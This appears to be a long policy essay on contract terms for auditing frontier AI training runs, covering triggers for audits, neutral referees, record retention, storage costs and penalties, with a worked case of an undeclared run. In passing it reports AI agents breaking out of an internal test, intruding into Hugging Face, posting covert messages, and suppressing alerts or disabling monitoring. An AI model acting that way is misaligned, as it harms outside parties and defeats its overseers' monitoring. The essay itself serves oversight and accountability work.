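Developers fear that an auditor will use a small irregularity as an excuse to read everything. The fear is reasonable, because real training logs are full of irregularities, and an auditor could use any of the K2 Team's 40 rollbacks as a pretext. Agreed numerical limits help prevent this, and so does a written question that the auditor has to answer with the records it opens. Asking for "specific facts" doesn't help much, because the logs contain so many. In a challenge inspection, the inspectors' mandate must match the request, and they must use the least intrusive method that will do the job. An audit clause could copy both rules. An auditor that finds a different problem should have to give notice again before pursuing it.

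A rival could also plant a leak by sending an auditor a forged email about a competitor's secret training run, hoping to tie up the competitor's engineers or learn something from the report. The sworn declaration in the TRAIN Act would deter some of this, but it would also deter honest employees who are afraid to give their names. The rule in *Florida v. J.L.* is more helpful because it would let the auditor accept a tip from anyone, provided that the auditor checks it against the developer's own records before asking for more. SB 53 similarly lets members of the public send reports to the state, but requires the Office of Emergency Services to review only the ones from developers. A forged email could still lead to an unnecessary preservation hold, but that burden on the developer seems tolerable.

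The most difficult objection to triggers is that they give developers a reason not to look for problems. If a worrying test result gives auditors access to the training log, a developer can avoid the audit by not running the test. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem in reporting laws. If a duty applies only when a risk assessment finds something, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, companies benefit from doing it carelessly or skipping it. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements, and would also let companies submit some reports anonymously so that they aren't punished for finding a problem. An audit contract could similarly list the tests and monitoring that the developer has to carry out, and treat a missed test the same way as a deleted record.

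Evidence from outside the company should also count as a trigger. KQED notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Blumenthal asks in his letter how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and to give third parties a way to report them. If an audit clause accepts evidence from these sources, a developer can't keep auditors out of its logs by staying unaware of an incident.

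A developer could reduce the need for triggers by giving auditors permanent access, as Anthropic has begun to do with METR. An embedded assessor would still need a trigger to see records its team can't already read, or to start an investigation the developer doesn't want. In October, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents, but that companies still had considerable control over which risks outsiders could investigate.

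### Who decides, and how quickly

The auditor can judge its own suspicions fastest and is usually the best informed. But it has its own interests, and may ignore a weak sign to keep its client or exaggerate one for publicity.

A regulator has more authority and less to lose, but public bodies struggled to get the facts in the Hugging Face case. California's emergency office concluded that the state's reporting law didn't cover the hack. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy groups asked the administration for an investigation supported by independent auditors. Letting a regulator make the first decision would also revive developers' worries about the government reading their secrets.

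A neutral referee avoids most of these problems if the parties appoint one when they sign the contract. If they wait until there is a dispute, the developer can delay the audit by rejecting every candidate. The referee must understand training logs, have no stake in the developer or its competitors, and be available at short notice. Few people meet all three conditions, so the parties should also name a deputy.

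The auditor and the referee could divide the work on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The auditor would send the developer and the referee a written notice with the facts, the question and the records it wants. The preservation hold would start at once, without anyone's approval, because a developer can delete files faster than a referee can rule. The auditor would get access to the first set of records after two working days unless the referee found the request frivolous, abusive or outside the contract. For a compute gap, the auditor would send the notice only after the ten days for an explanation had passed.

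For the second set, which could include rollouts, checkpoints and the full training log, the burden should shift to the auditor, who would have to convince the referee that it had reasonable suspicion. The referee would have five working days to decide. If the referee missed the deadline, the auditor would get access, since otherwise the developer would benefit from every delay. Even with both stages, the auditor would have the full log within about seven working days of giving notice. By comparison, OpenAI's agents began breaking out of their test on about 9 July, and OpenAI and METR didn't agree on the terms of an investigation until 29 July.

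The referee should also review each for-cause audit afterwards, and make the auditor pay the developer's costs if the auditor abused the right. An honest mistake shouldn't count as abuse. If a single sign means a 14% chance of misreporting, the developer will have reported the run accurately in about six out of seven inquiries that start from one, and an auditor that had to pay for all of those would soon stop asking.

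## How long records and access should last

A for-cause audit achieves little if the developer has deleted the records after the retention period, or if the auditor's right to see them ended with the survival period. A contract can set these two periods and the terms of a preservation hold separately, but a mistake in any one can make the others useless.

Suppose a contract lets an auditor return for five years after its engagement, but the developer deletes its scheduler logs after six months. In the third year, a former employee reports an undeclared training run. The auditor has good grounds to investigate and a valid right of access, but the logs for that run are gone. If the contract set no retention period, deleting them did not breach it.

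The opposite mistake is to require the developer to keep its records for ten years but end the auditor's access after 18 months. The evidence then exists for another eight and a half years, but the developer can refuse to show it to anyone who lacks a court order.

A hold can't restore deleted files, and it doesn't give anyone a right to read the files it saves. If an auditor gives notice in the last month of a five-year survival period, the developer could preserve every file and wait for the right of access to expire. The survival period should therefore continue for as long as any hold does. The US federal purchasing clause similarly keeps the records of a dispute available until the dispute is finally resolved.

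### How quickly hidden breaches surface

Nobody knows how long a hidden breach in a training run usually takes to come to light, but an illustrative rate helps in comparing periods. Suppose the discovery rate is a constant 0.3 a year. A breach that is still hidden then has about a 0.6% chance of surfacing in the next week, however old it is. The share of breaches that surface within t years is

1 − e^(−0.3t)

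where e is about 2.718.

| Time since the breach | Share that has surfaced |
|---|---|
| Six months | 14% |
| One year | 26% |
| 18 months | 36% |
| Three years | 59% |
| Five years | 78% |
| Ten years | 95% |

These figures can be used to estimate the effect of deleting logs too early or ending access too early, assuming that all the periods start when the breach happens. With five years of access and six months of logs, 78 out of 100 breaches would surface while the auditor still had access, but the logs for 64 of those would be gone. With ten years of logs and 18 months of access, 36 would surface in time, and another 59 would surface after access ended but while the logs still existed.

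Longer periods also bring diminishing returns. Extending both periods from five years to ten would catch another 17 breaches in 100, and extending them from ten to fifteen would catch only 4 more.

The conclusion depends on the rate, however. At a rate of 0.1 a year, only 39% of breaches would surface within five years and 63% within ten, so even ten years would look short. At 1 a year, 99% would surface within five years. The rate probably isn't constant either, because people are more likely to notice a problem while a model has many users than after everyone has stopped running it. Some breaches will never surface, although the formula assumes that they all do eventually.

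### What current laws make companies keep

Several AI laws set retention periods. The main one in Europe is the European Union's AI Act, including *Article 54* on the representatives of foreign developers. Developers of general-purpose models can use an EU code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Two of its chapters contain retention periods: the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) and the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025).

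New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote this year in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets transparency rules for frontier developers. California's auditor registration law, AB 1405, also has a retention rule (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

| Law or code | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Logs that the system generates automatically, where they control them | At least six months | European Union |
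| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Technical documentation and quality management records | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service | European Union |
| AI Act, Article 54 | EU representatives of foreign developers of general-purpose models | A copy of the technical documentation | Ten years after the model goes on the market | European Union |
| Code of practice, transparency | Signatories with general-purpose models | Earlier versions of the model documentation | Until ten years after the model goes on the market | European Union |
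| Code of practice, safety | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety measures | At least ten years after the model goes on the market | European Union |
| Code of practice, safety | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Information gathered on serious incidents | At least five years from the document or the incident, whichever is later | European Union |
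| RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developers | Information they redact from the documents they must publish | Five years | New York State Senate |
| AB 1405 | Registered auditors | What they gave the audited company, and the documentation behind their results | At least ten years | CalMatters |

None of these rules expressly requires a developer to keep a training log or the scheduler entries behind its compute total. The AI Act's six-month rule covers only the logs that a finished system produces in use, such as a record of each decision by a recruitment tool, and it isn't in force yet. An amendment this July postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for systems built into other products is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

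The ten-year rules cover documents that a developer writes about its model. In 2036 an official could read how much computation a developer said it had used in 2026, but the developer might have deleted every record that could confirm the figure. Companies' own policies don't necessarily require them to keep those records either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, sets no retention period for training logs or compute records.

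The code's incident rule comes closer to protecting the logs. Signatories have to investigate the causes of a serious incident and keep all the relevant information they gather. A developer that retrieves rollouts to find out why a model attacked another company's network should arguably keep those rollouts for five years. But the rule covers only incidents that somebody has noticed, and only the records the developer chose to examine.

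Under a narrow rule in New York's RAISE Act, a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document must keep the original text for five years. The Act doesn't specify when the five years begin, though publication is the natural reading. Failing to keep the text isn't on the Act's list of violations that carry civil penalties, and those penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment brought the Act closer to California's SB 53, which has the same five-year rule.

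AB 1405 applies to the auditor and could conflict with an access contract. The Royal United Services Institute's security framework recommends that assessors destroy their data when access ends, but under AB 1405 a registered auditor in California will have to keep whatever is necessary to show the basis of its results. If those results are based on 40 pages of a training log, the auditor may need to keep those pages. A contract should therefore exempt such material from any duty to destroy data and specify how the auditor must protect it.

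The law covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. It may not cover a private inspection of a training run, so the contract should also set how long the auditor must keep records.

Auditors can also lose access to records if the company goes out of business. Article 18 of the AI Act leaves each EU country to decide how documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt within the ten-year retention period. An auditor with only a contract would be worse off, because it would have to request the records from an administrator who wants to sell the company's assets and has no money for storage. The parties could prevent this loss of access by paying a storage company in advance to hold an encrypted copy of the most important records.

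The contract also has to bind the company that holds the training logs. OpenAI's framework names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most capable models in the EU, while OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. A promise from one subsidiary to keep its own records does little to preserve the training logs if another subsidiary has them.

### When the clock should start

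In ordinary contracts, the survival period often starts when the contract ends, which works because the service usually stops at about the same time. But an AI audit may end before the developer releases the model. The developer can then use the weights for years and build other models from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. If a training run in 2027 rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers, that tendency could still be present in a model released in 2031, long after the auditor's contract ended.

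In a hypothetical case, a model's training run ends in March 2027 and its audit ends that June. The developer releases the model in September 2027, withdraws it in September 2030, and retires the last model built on it in December 2033. A five-year survival period could end as early as March 2032 or as late as December 2038, depending on which of these events started it.

| Starting point | Access ends | Main weakness |
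|---|---|---|
| End of the training run | March 2032 | A model built on this one stays in use for another 21 months |
| End of the audit engagement | June 2032 | A developer can end access sooner by ending the engagement sooner |
| Last deployment of the model | September 2035 | The parties may disagree about what counts as deployment |
| Retirement of every model derived from it | December 2038 | The date may never arrive |

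The end of the training run is the easiest date to prove, because the final checkpoint and the scheduler log both record it. But a period counted from that date does not depend on how long people use the model. The EU's ten-year period, which starts at market release, has the same weakness, although its greater length makes the problem less serious. In this example, it would end in September 2037.

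The EU rule can also leave little time for later documents. Under the transparency chapter, a developer that updates its documentation must keep the previous version until ten years after the model went on the market. If it replaces a version in the ninth year, it can discard the old one a year later. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) handles long-lived products better. It requires manufacturers' representatives to keep documents for ten years or for as long as the manufacturer supports the product, whichever is longer.

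American lawmakers have tried tying retention periods to how long a model remains available. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years. The original RAISE Act set the same period for safety protocols, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, but the amended Act requires only a flat five years. If a model stayed on sale for six years, the original version would have required the developer to keep the protocol for eleven. The amended version would let the developer discard the unredacted protocol from the model's launch after five years, while the model was still on sale.

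An audit clause should define "deployment" to include internal use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test of an unreleased model. The amended RAISE Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a model that a company uses only internally is never deployed. If a survival period starts at the model's last deployment, a judge could find that it never started or that it has already ended. The EU's ten-year period has a similar problem, since an internal model never goes on the market.

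Counting the access period from the retirement of every derived model fits the risk best, but auditors' right of access can then last forever. If a developer publishes its weights, anyone can keep building on them without telling the developer or the auditors. A developer that keeps its weights private might still base each new model on the last, and its logs from 2027 would then stay open to auditors for as long as it remained in business. The clause could deal with published weights by counting only models that the developer or its affiliates use, sell or license, and with successive private models by setting a maximum length for the access period.

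A reasonable rule would keep access open until five years after the developer last uses, offers or builds on the model, with a limit of fifteen years from the end of the training run. Access for the made-up model would end in December 2038, more than three years before the limit. The developer should have to tell the auditor when it retires a model, and the five years shouldn't begin until it gives that notice. California will have a similar rule for complaints about auditors, which its agency must keep for as long as the auditor is registered, plus ten years.

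The retention period has to begin as soon as the developer creates a record. If it started only at the end of the run or on the day of release, the developer could legally delete the records of an embarrassing restart before then.

### What storage costs

Developers can object that training records are enormous. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier compute calculation gives a sense of the scale. A full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the training software needs to resume. One checkpoint is therefore

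(4 × 10¹¹) × 14 = 5.6 × 10¹² bytes, or 5.6 terabytes,

and a hundred of them take 560 terabytes.

Ordinary cloud storage costs roughly $0.02 per gigabyte a month at list prices. Archive storage, where data may take hours to retrieve, costs roughly $0.001. The calculation below uses these round prices and leaves out retrieval fees. For comparison, the 25 million chip-hours that trained the model would cost $50 million at $2 each.

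| Records | Size in terabytes | Ten years, ordinary storage | Ten years, archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 checkpoints, parameters only | 80 | $190,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 full checkpoints | 560 | $1.3 million | $67,000 |
| 1,000 full checkpoints | 5,600 | $13 million | $670,000 |
| Text of 100 million rollouts | 40 | $96,000 | $5,000 |
| A one-gigabyte copy of the working environment for each rollout | 100,000 | $240 million | $12 million |

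Keeping a hundred full checkpoints in archival storage for ten years would cost about 0.13% as much as the training run, and ordinary storage would cost under 3%. Even if storage prices doubled, cost would be a poor reason to delete the checkpoints.

Keeping a thousand checkpoints instead of a hundred may be worth the extra money. The shortest piece of training that an auditor can re-run between two saved checkpoints costs about $500,000 with a hundred checkpoints, because it is 1% of the run, and about $50,000 with a thousand. Archiving the other 900 checkpoints for ten years costs about $600,000, so the $900,000 saved on two re-runs would more than pay for it.

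The text of the rollouts would take up little space, about as much as seven full checkpoints. The table assumes 100,000 tokens per rollout, or ten trillion tokens in total, at 4 bytes per token. Generating them with this model would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 22% of its pretraining compute.

The text alone may not show everything an agent did. An agent that writes software or attacks a test network changes files on a virtual computer, and an investigator may need a copy of that computer. If each rollout's copy took a gigabyte, which is a guess, keeping every copy in ordinary storage would cost nearly five times as much as pretraining the model, while archiving a random 1% would cost $120,000 over ten years. A developer could reduce the total by storing only the files that changed. The developer should also keep copies from rollouts that set off a monitoring alert, since a random sample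 would miss most of them.

Auditors also need to be able to read old records. A checkpoint from 2027 will be hard to use in 2037 without the training code, the right versions of other software, and an explanation of the abbreviations in the log. Storing these with the checkpoint takes little effort, while reconstructing them after the engineers have left could take months.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

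A copyright case against OpenAI shows how a preservation hold works and why it can upset people outside the dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the courts later combined its case with those of other publishers and authors. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT conversations for copies of their articles, but OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them.

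On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws might require it. The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business users of OpenAI's API, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or to customers with agreements that OpenAI would store none of their data.

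OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who weren't part of the lawsuit. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Judge Wang refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to protect his own conversations, and rejected his claim that the order amounted to mass surveillance.

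The duty to save newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, along with future conversations from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant and offered to search for the relevant ones itself, but Judge Stein upheld that order too in January 2026.

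The hold came almost 17 months after the Times sued, and it couldn't recover anything OpenAI had erased by then. With a 30-day deletion cycle, a hold can save a conversation only if it arrives within 30 days of the deletion request. At the illustrative discovery rate of 0.3 a year, only about 2% of hidden breaches would surface that quickly. Holds therefore work well for known disputes, but only a retention period can protect evidence of a breach that nobody suspects yet. The authors' part of the litigation involves two datasets of books that OpenAI deleted in 2022, before any of these plaintiffs had sued.

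The order's breadth caused much of the privacy problem. It covered the conversations of an enormous number of people because nobody could tell in advance which ones would matter. An auditor's hold can usually be much narrower. A notice about a compute gap, for example, would cover scheduler entries, configuration files and checkpoints for certain weeks, which contain little personal data beyond staff names. The privacy problem would return if the auditor needed to see how a released model had behaved with customers, or if the developer had trained the model on customers' conversations.

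For records that contain people's conversations, an audit clause could adopt the safeguards that the parties in the OpenAI case agreed on only after months of argument. The developer would store the held records separately, restrict who could open them, and give the auditor a random sample without names. The hold should expire after, say, six months unless the neutral referee renews it. That would leave time for the two-week inquiry and 12-week investigation that the clause might allow, and the developer wouldn't keep the conversations indefinitely because of a forgotten notice.

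### Inspecting the training data

The publishers in the same case also inspected OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI set up for them. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. The publishers' team had spent more than 150 hours searching the data that month. OpenAI recovered much of the erased material, but without the original file names and folder structure, so the publishers couldn't use it to show where their articles had gone into the models.

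The publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI denied losing any evidence and blamed a change to the machine's settings that the publishers had requested. Either way, the inspectors had to repeat about a week of work because their only copy was on equipment that OpenAI controlled.

An auditor in a developer's reading room would face the same risk. The contract should require a daily backup of the auditor's notes, queries and results, encrypted so the developer can't read it and stored where the developer can't delete it. The developer could still check anything the auditor wants to take out of the room. Without a backup, a registered auditor in California could also lose the documentation that AB 1405 requires it to keep for ten years.

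### The case against keeping everything

The longer an archive is kept, the more likely it is to be stolen. If the chance of theft were 1% each year, it would be about 3% over three years and nearly 10% over ten. Keeping the archive for ten years instead of three would also raise the share of hidden breaches that surface from 59% to 95%. For a list of jobs and chip-hours, that benefit seems worth the added risk, because an old list is of little use to a thief.

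Checkpoints are a harder case because a thief who steals one gets the model. Its commercial value falls as better models appear, but a checkpoint from before safety training may help with dangerous requests that the released version refuses. The developer has to protect the weights anyway while it is using the model, so the archive adds the most risk after the developer retires the model. OpenAI's framework describes encryption, continuous monitoring, and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights. An archive should have at least the same protection. It could also be offline, with the decryption key split between the developer and the referee so that neither could open a checkpoint alone.

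European data protection law generally lets a company keep identifiable personal data only for as long as it needs the data for a legitimate purpose. A private contract with an auditor doesn't override that rule, and even the AI Act's six-month minimum for system logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A developer would probably struggle to justify keeping every customer conversation for fifteen years in case an auditor asked for it. It could remove names and other identifying details early, after lodging hashes of the original and edited versions so that the auditor can tell an honest edit from tampering. But people often identify themselves mid-conversation, and automatic tools miss some of those details.

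Keeping all records for the same period avoids arguments over whether a file is a checkpoint or an evaluation result, and it prevents a dishonest developer from getting rid of a record early by relabeling it. It also keeps related records available together, which matters because a loss curve is much weaker evidence once the checkpoints behind it are gone. But a period long enough for compute records would be expensive and risky for everything else, while one short enough for personal data would leave most hidden breaches without evidence.

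Separate retention periods for different records seem better, as long as there are only a few of them.

| Records | Suggested retention period |
|---|---|
| Hashes, job lists, bills, configuration files, loss curves, restart and intervention notes, test results and approvals | Until the auditor's right of access ends |
| Rollout text and rewards | Five years after the training run, then a random 1% until access ends |
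| Full checkpoints | All agreed checkpoints for three years after the run, then ten spread across it until access ends |
| Copies of agents' working environments | One year for all of them, then a random 1% and any linked to a monitoring alert for another four |

Under this schedule, an auditor could re-run any agreed segment of training for the 59% of breaches that surface within three years. For breaches found later, the auditor would have the complete log and ten checkpoints. It could still test what the model could do at different stages, but re-running the training between two checkpoints would cost about $5 million. This is a real loss, and it might be reasonable to require a developer with an especially dangerous model to keep more.

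The right of access needs only one period for all records. Until the survival period ends, the auditor should be able to request any record that still exists, even if the developer kept it longer than required. At least 30 days before each scheduled deletion, the developer should send the auditor a list of what it plans to delete. As under the Medicare rule for health plans, the auditor could then ask the developer to keep a particular group of records longer without accusing it of wrongdoing. The referee could refuse a request that was too broad or would keep personal data without a good reason.

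## A draft clause applied to a disputed training run

The short clause below illustrates how the terms discussed so far fit together. No developer or auditor has adopted it, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to the law governing the contract.

| Subject | Draft term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The auditor holds these rights in its own name, and ending the engagement doesn't end them. If the auditor closes, the referee appoints a successor. | A right that belongs to a customer or investor lapses when that party loses interest. |
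| Records and systems | The rights cover the training logs, checkpoints, rollouts and compute records of every job, or chain of linked jobs, above 100,000 chip-hours, plus a list of all smaller jobs and the systems that hold these records. They don't cover legal advice, but giving a lawyer a copy of a log doesn't exempt the log. | A list limited to the audited model would leave out any run the developer didn't declare. |
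| Routine access | Once a year during the engagement, the auditor compares the job list with bills and chip inventories, and re-runs segments of training that it chooses. The developer sends hashes of its logs to the referee every hour. | Scheduled checks accuse nobody, and the hashes fix the records before anyone knows what a dispute will be about. |
| Triggers | An unexplained gap of 1.5 million chip-hours, a failed integrity check, a serious incident, a documented whistleblower report, a contradicted factual claim or a missing record opens the relevant compute records or incident files. The auditor needs the referee's approval for training logs and checkpoints, except after a failed integrity check. | Each trigger is a fact that the auditor can state and the developer can dispute. |
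| Survival | The rights last until five years after the developer last uses, offers or builds on the model, with a limit of 15 years from the end of training. They continue during any open inquiry. | A model can cause harm long after its audit. |
| Preservation hold | The developer stops deleting the relevant records when it receives the auditor's first written question. The hold ends after six months unless the referee renews it. | The developer could otherwise delete records while preparing its answer. |
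| Secure access | The auditor reads sensitive records on site, runs its own queries and keeps an encrypted backup of its notes. The developer supplies the computing power. | An exported file shows only what the developer selected. |
| Redactions | The developer may remove customer data, security details and training methods from the published report, but not findings. The auditor marks each redaction and explains whether it affects the conclusions. | Readers need to know how much the missing text matters. |
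| Referee | Both sides appoint a referee and a deputy when they sign. If the referee misses a deadline, the auditor gets access. | A developer could otherwise gain time by rejecting candidates or prolonging the argument. |
| Cost | The developer deposits $1 million with a third party, and the referee releases it for inquiries. The developer pays the full cost if the auditor finds a material false statement. The auditor pays if it abused its rights. | Once the engagement has ended, nobody is paying the auditor. |
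| Cloud providers | The developer uses only providers that have promised the auditor in writing to keep compute records and supply them directly. | A contract between the auditor and the developer doesn't bind a cloud company. |
| Sale | The developer transfers models and records only to a buyer that has signed this clause. | The buyer of a company's assets doesn't automatically take on its promises. |
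| Refusal | While the developer disobeys the referee, the auditor suspends its earlier report, and the developer makes daily payments and releases no new frontier model. The auditor may also inform regulators. | Delay has to cost the developer more than it gains. |

The redaction term is based on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks. The company promises to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and to try to justify each one briefly. Its outside reviewers judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they matter to any disagreement with the report.

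But the policy also bars reviewers from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". A reviewer who found 15 million unexplained chip-hours might be unable to publish the number, because it would reveal about $30 million of spending. The draft should therefore always let the auditor publish compute totals to one significant figure and say whether a run crossed a legal threshold.

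### Fifteen million chip-hours, two years later

Suppose a developer finishes training a 400-billion-parameter model in March 2027, and the audit engagement ends that June. The developer tells the auditor that the run took 25 million chip-hours, which matches the auditor's own estimate. In June 2029, a former finance employee sends the auditor a cloud invoice for 40 million chip-hours on the same account.

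The auditor asks the cloud company for the account's total, and the company confirms the 40 million. The auditor can now rely on the company's figure without involving the employee.

On day 0, a Monday, the auditor asks the developer in writing what used the other 15 million chip-hours. The question includes the two totals, the account and the period. The developer must immediately stop deleting the account's scheduler entries, chip telemetry, bills, configuration files, training logs and checkpoints.

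The developer answers on day 9 that the run was slower than planned and that several attempts failed. It attaches log entries, which the auditor checks against the hashes from 2027. The entries show an average utilisation of 36%, so the run needed about 28 million chip-hours, and the abandoned attempts took another 2 million. That leaves 10 million chip-hours unexplained, which at 40% utilisation is enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

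On day 11 the auditor requests the scheduler entries, telemetry and bills to find out what used those 10 million chip-hours. The referee has two working days to block the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the clause, but does not block it. The auditor gets the records on day 15 and finds a chain of jobs named "evaluation" that used 8,000 chips for 52 days, or almost exactly 10 million chip-hours. None of these jobs has a configuration file in the records.

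On day 22 the auditor asks the referee for access to the configuration, training log and checkpoints of those jobs, and to the research team's internal messages. The developer objects that the jobs belonged to another project. The referee rules on day 29 that the job list supports a reasonable suspicion of an undeclared training run, and that the clause covers every job of this size. The referee refuses access to the messages because the auditor hasn't explained why the logs wouldn't be enough.

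The auditor then works on the developer's premises. It queries the live scheduler to check that the exported entries were complete, and re-runs a short segment of training to confirm that the log matches the checkpoints. The auditor finds that the jobs trained a model with 160 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Staff say that the company used the model internally.

The full inquiry may take up to 12 weeks. The developer then has 14 days to correct factual errors and propose redactions, and the auditor attaches the developer's reply to the report. About four months after the first question, the auditor publishes its finding that the developer understated its compute and trained an undeclared model above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The developer pays for the inquiry. The auditor leaves regulators to decide whether the developer broke the law, which would depend partly on whether it ever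 put the model on the market.

Routine access should have caught the disputed run in 2027, when the auditor compared the job list with the invoices. That check could have failed if the developer had supplied an incomplete list and the auditor had checked it only against invoices the developer chose. The inquiry began only because a finance employee came forward.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, six or seven would have appeared in the two years since the engagement ended, and the auditor would also need to ask which of the developer's later models had learned from the undeclared one.

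### How the result changes with the facts

The dispute would end quickly if it came from an innocent accounting error. Suppose the finance department charged a customer-service cluster to the wrong account. The developer would send the serving logs, and the auditor would compare them with the cloud company's records without anyone opening a checkpoint.

The auditor should still write a closing note, so that the referee can later check that the auditor didn't drop the question to please the developer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes testing whether people understand research that AI systems do for them, similarly requires auditors to report their evidence and reasons if they decide not to hold an audit.

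Logs deleted on schedule are a harder case. If the clause had covered only the audited model, the developer could have deleted the other model's logs after six months without breaking any promise. The auditor could then show that 8,000 chips ran for 52 days, but not what they computed. It should report that computing time as unexplained without presuming wrongdoing, because a developer must be able to rely on an agreed deletion schedule. The draft mostly avoids this problem by covering every large job, though the developer could still have deleted most copies of agents' working environments after a year.

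**Logs deleted after notice** are different because the developer has broken the hold. If an employee deliberately deleted the checkpoints on day 3, the auditor should presume that the missing hours were spent training an undeclared model until the developer shows otherwise. If an automatic clean-up program deleted them because nobody remembered to switch it off, the auditor should report the broken hold and the lost evidence without presuming what the files contained. Information lost through negligence could have favoured either side, as the committee note to the US federal rule on lost electronic evidence, reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 37*, explains.

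An AI agent could also delete the records. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state notes in its complaint that OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such a deletion would itself be a serious incident and would open further records to audit. The clause can't recover the checkpoints in any of these cases, but the hashes and the cloud company's records would survive.

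A refusal on trade-secret grounds may be sincere. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Under the draft, secrecy can affect where the auditor reads a file and what it publishes, but it can't prevent the auditor from reading the file. The referee could also inspect the configuration privately and give the auditor only the parameter and token counts.

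If the developer won't show the file to the referee either, the clause's penalties are the only remedy left. The auditor can't make up for the missing file with extra queries, the kind of substitute Goyal and colleagues tested, because the developer never released the undeclared model.

The effect of a sale on the auditor's rights depends on what the buyer acquires. If it acquires the developer's shares, the company still exists and the clause still binds it. If it acquires only the models and records, it normally takes on the clause only if it agrees to. The developer would breach the draft clause by selling to a buyer that hadn't signed it, but the auditor might then have a claim against a company with no assets. The auditor would still get the compute records under the cloud company's separate promise.

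The draft is weakest on insolvency. In a US bankruptcy, the trustee can usually reject a contract that burdens the estate, which leaves the auditor with a claim for damages alongside the other creditors. A prepaid encrypted archive would help if the storage company had its own contract with the auditor and the referee held a key. If the $1 million deposit is legally separate from the developer's assets, it could pay for the inquiry.

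### Penalties for a developer that gains from delay

Suppose the developer in the dispute is about to sell shares, and keeping the undeclared model secret for another 90 days is worth $100 million to it. The developer then has a good reason to ignore the referee unless doing so would cost it more than $100 million.

The auditor's fastest response is to change its own opinion. A financial auditor that can't get enough evidence issues a qualified opinion if the problem is limited, and gives no opinion if the missing evidence could undermine the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the standards behind this practice and argue that AI auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They also propose that audit conclusions lose validity when their underlying assumptions fail.

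Here, the auditor could suspend its 2027 report on the day the developer disobeyed the referee. If the share buyers had insisted on a valid audit report, the sale might collapse and the developer would lose the whole $100 million. But if nobody relied on the report, suspending it would cost the developer little.

**Agreed payments** are easier to calculate. At $1 million a day, a 90-day refusal costs $90 million, which is less than the developer gains. If the developer thinks it has only a 50% chance of paying, the expected cost falls to $45 million, and the rate would have to exceed about $2.2 million a day to deter a refusal.

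A court might not enforce such a rate. English courts refuse to enforce a payment that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, and American courts generally ask whether the amount was a reasonable forecast of the loss. An auditor loses little money when a developer delays, so the contract should explain the public interest in prompt access. The developer could also deposit the money in advance and would then have to sue to get it back.

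**Court orders** are stronger once a judge grants them, because disobeying one can be contempt of court. But they don't undo any delay the developer has already gained. If the parties agree to treat the referee's decision as an arbitration award, a court can usually enforce it without rehearing the whole dispute.

In a federal lawsuit, Rule 37 also lets a judge order a party to produce records. The side that loses the dispute over producing them normally has to pay the other side's expenses for that dispute. If a party disobeys the order, the judge can treat the disputed facts as established.

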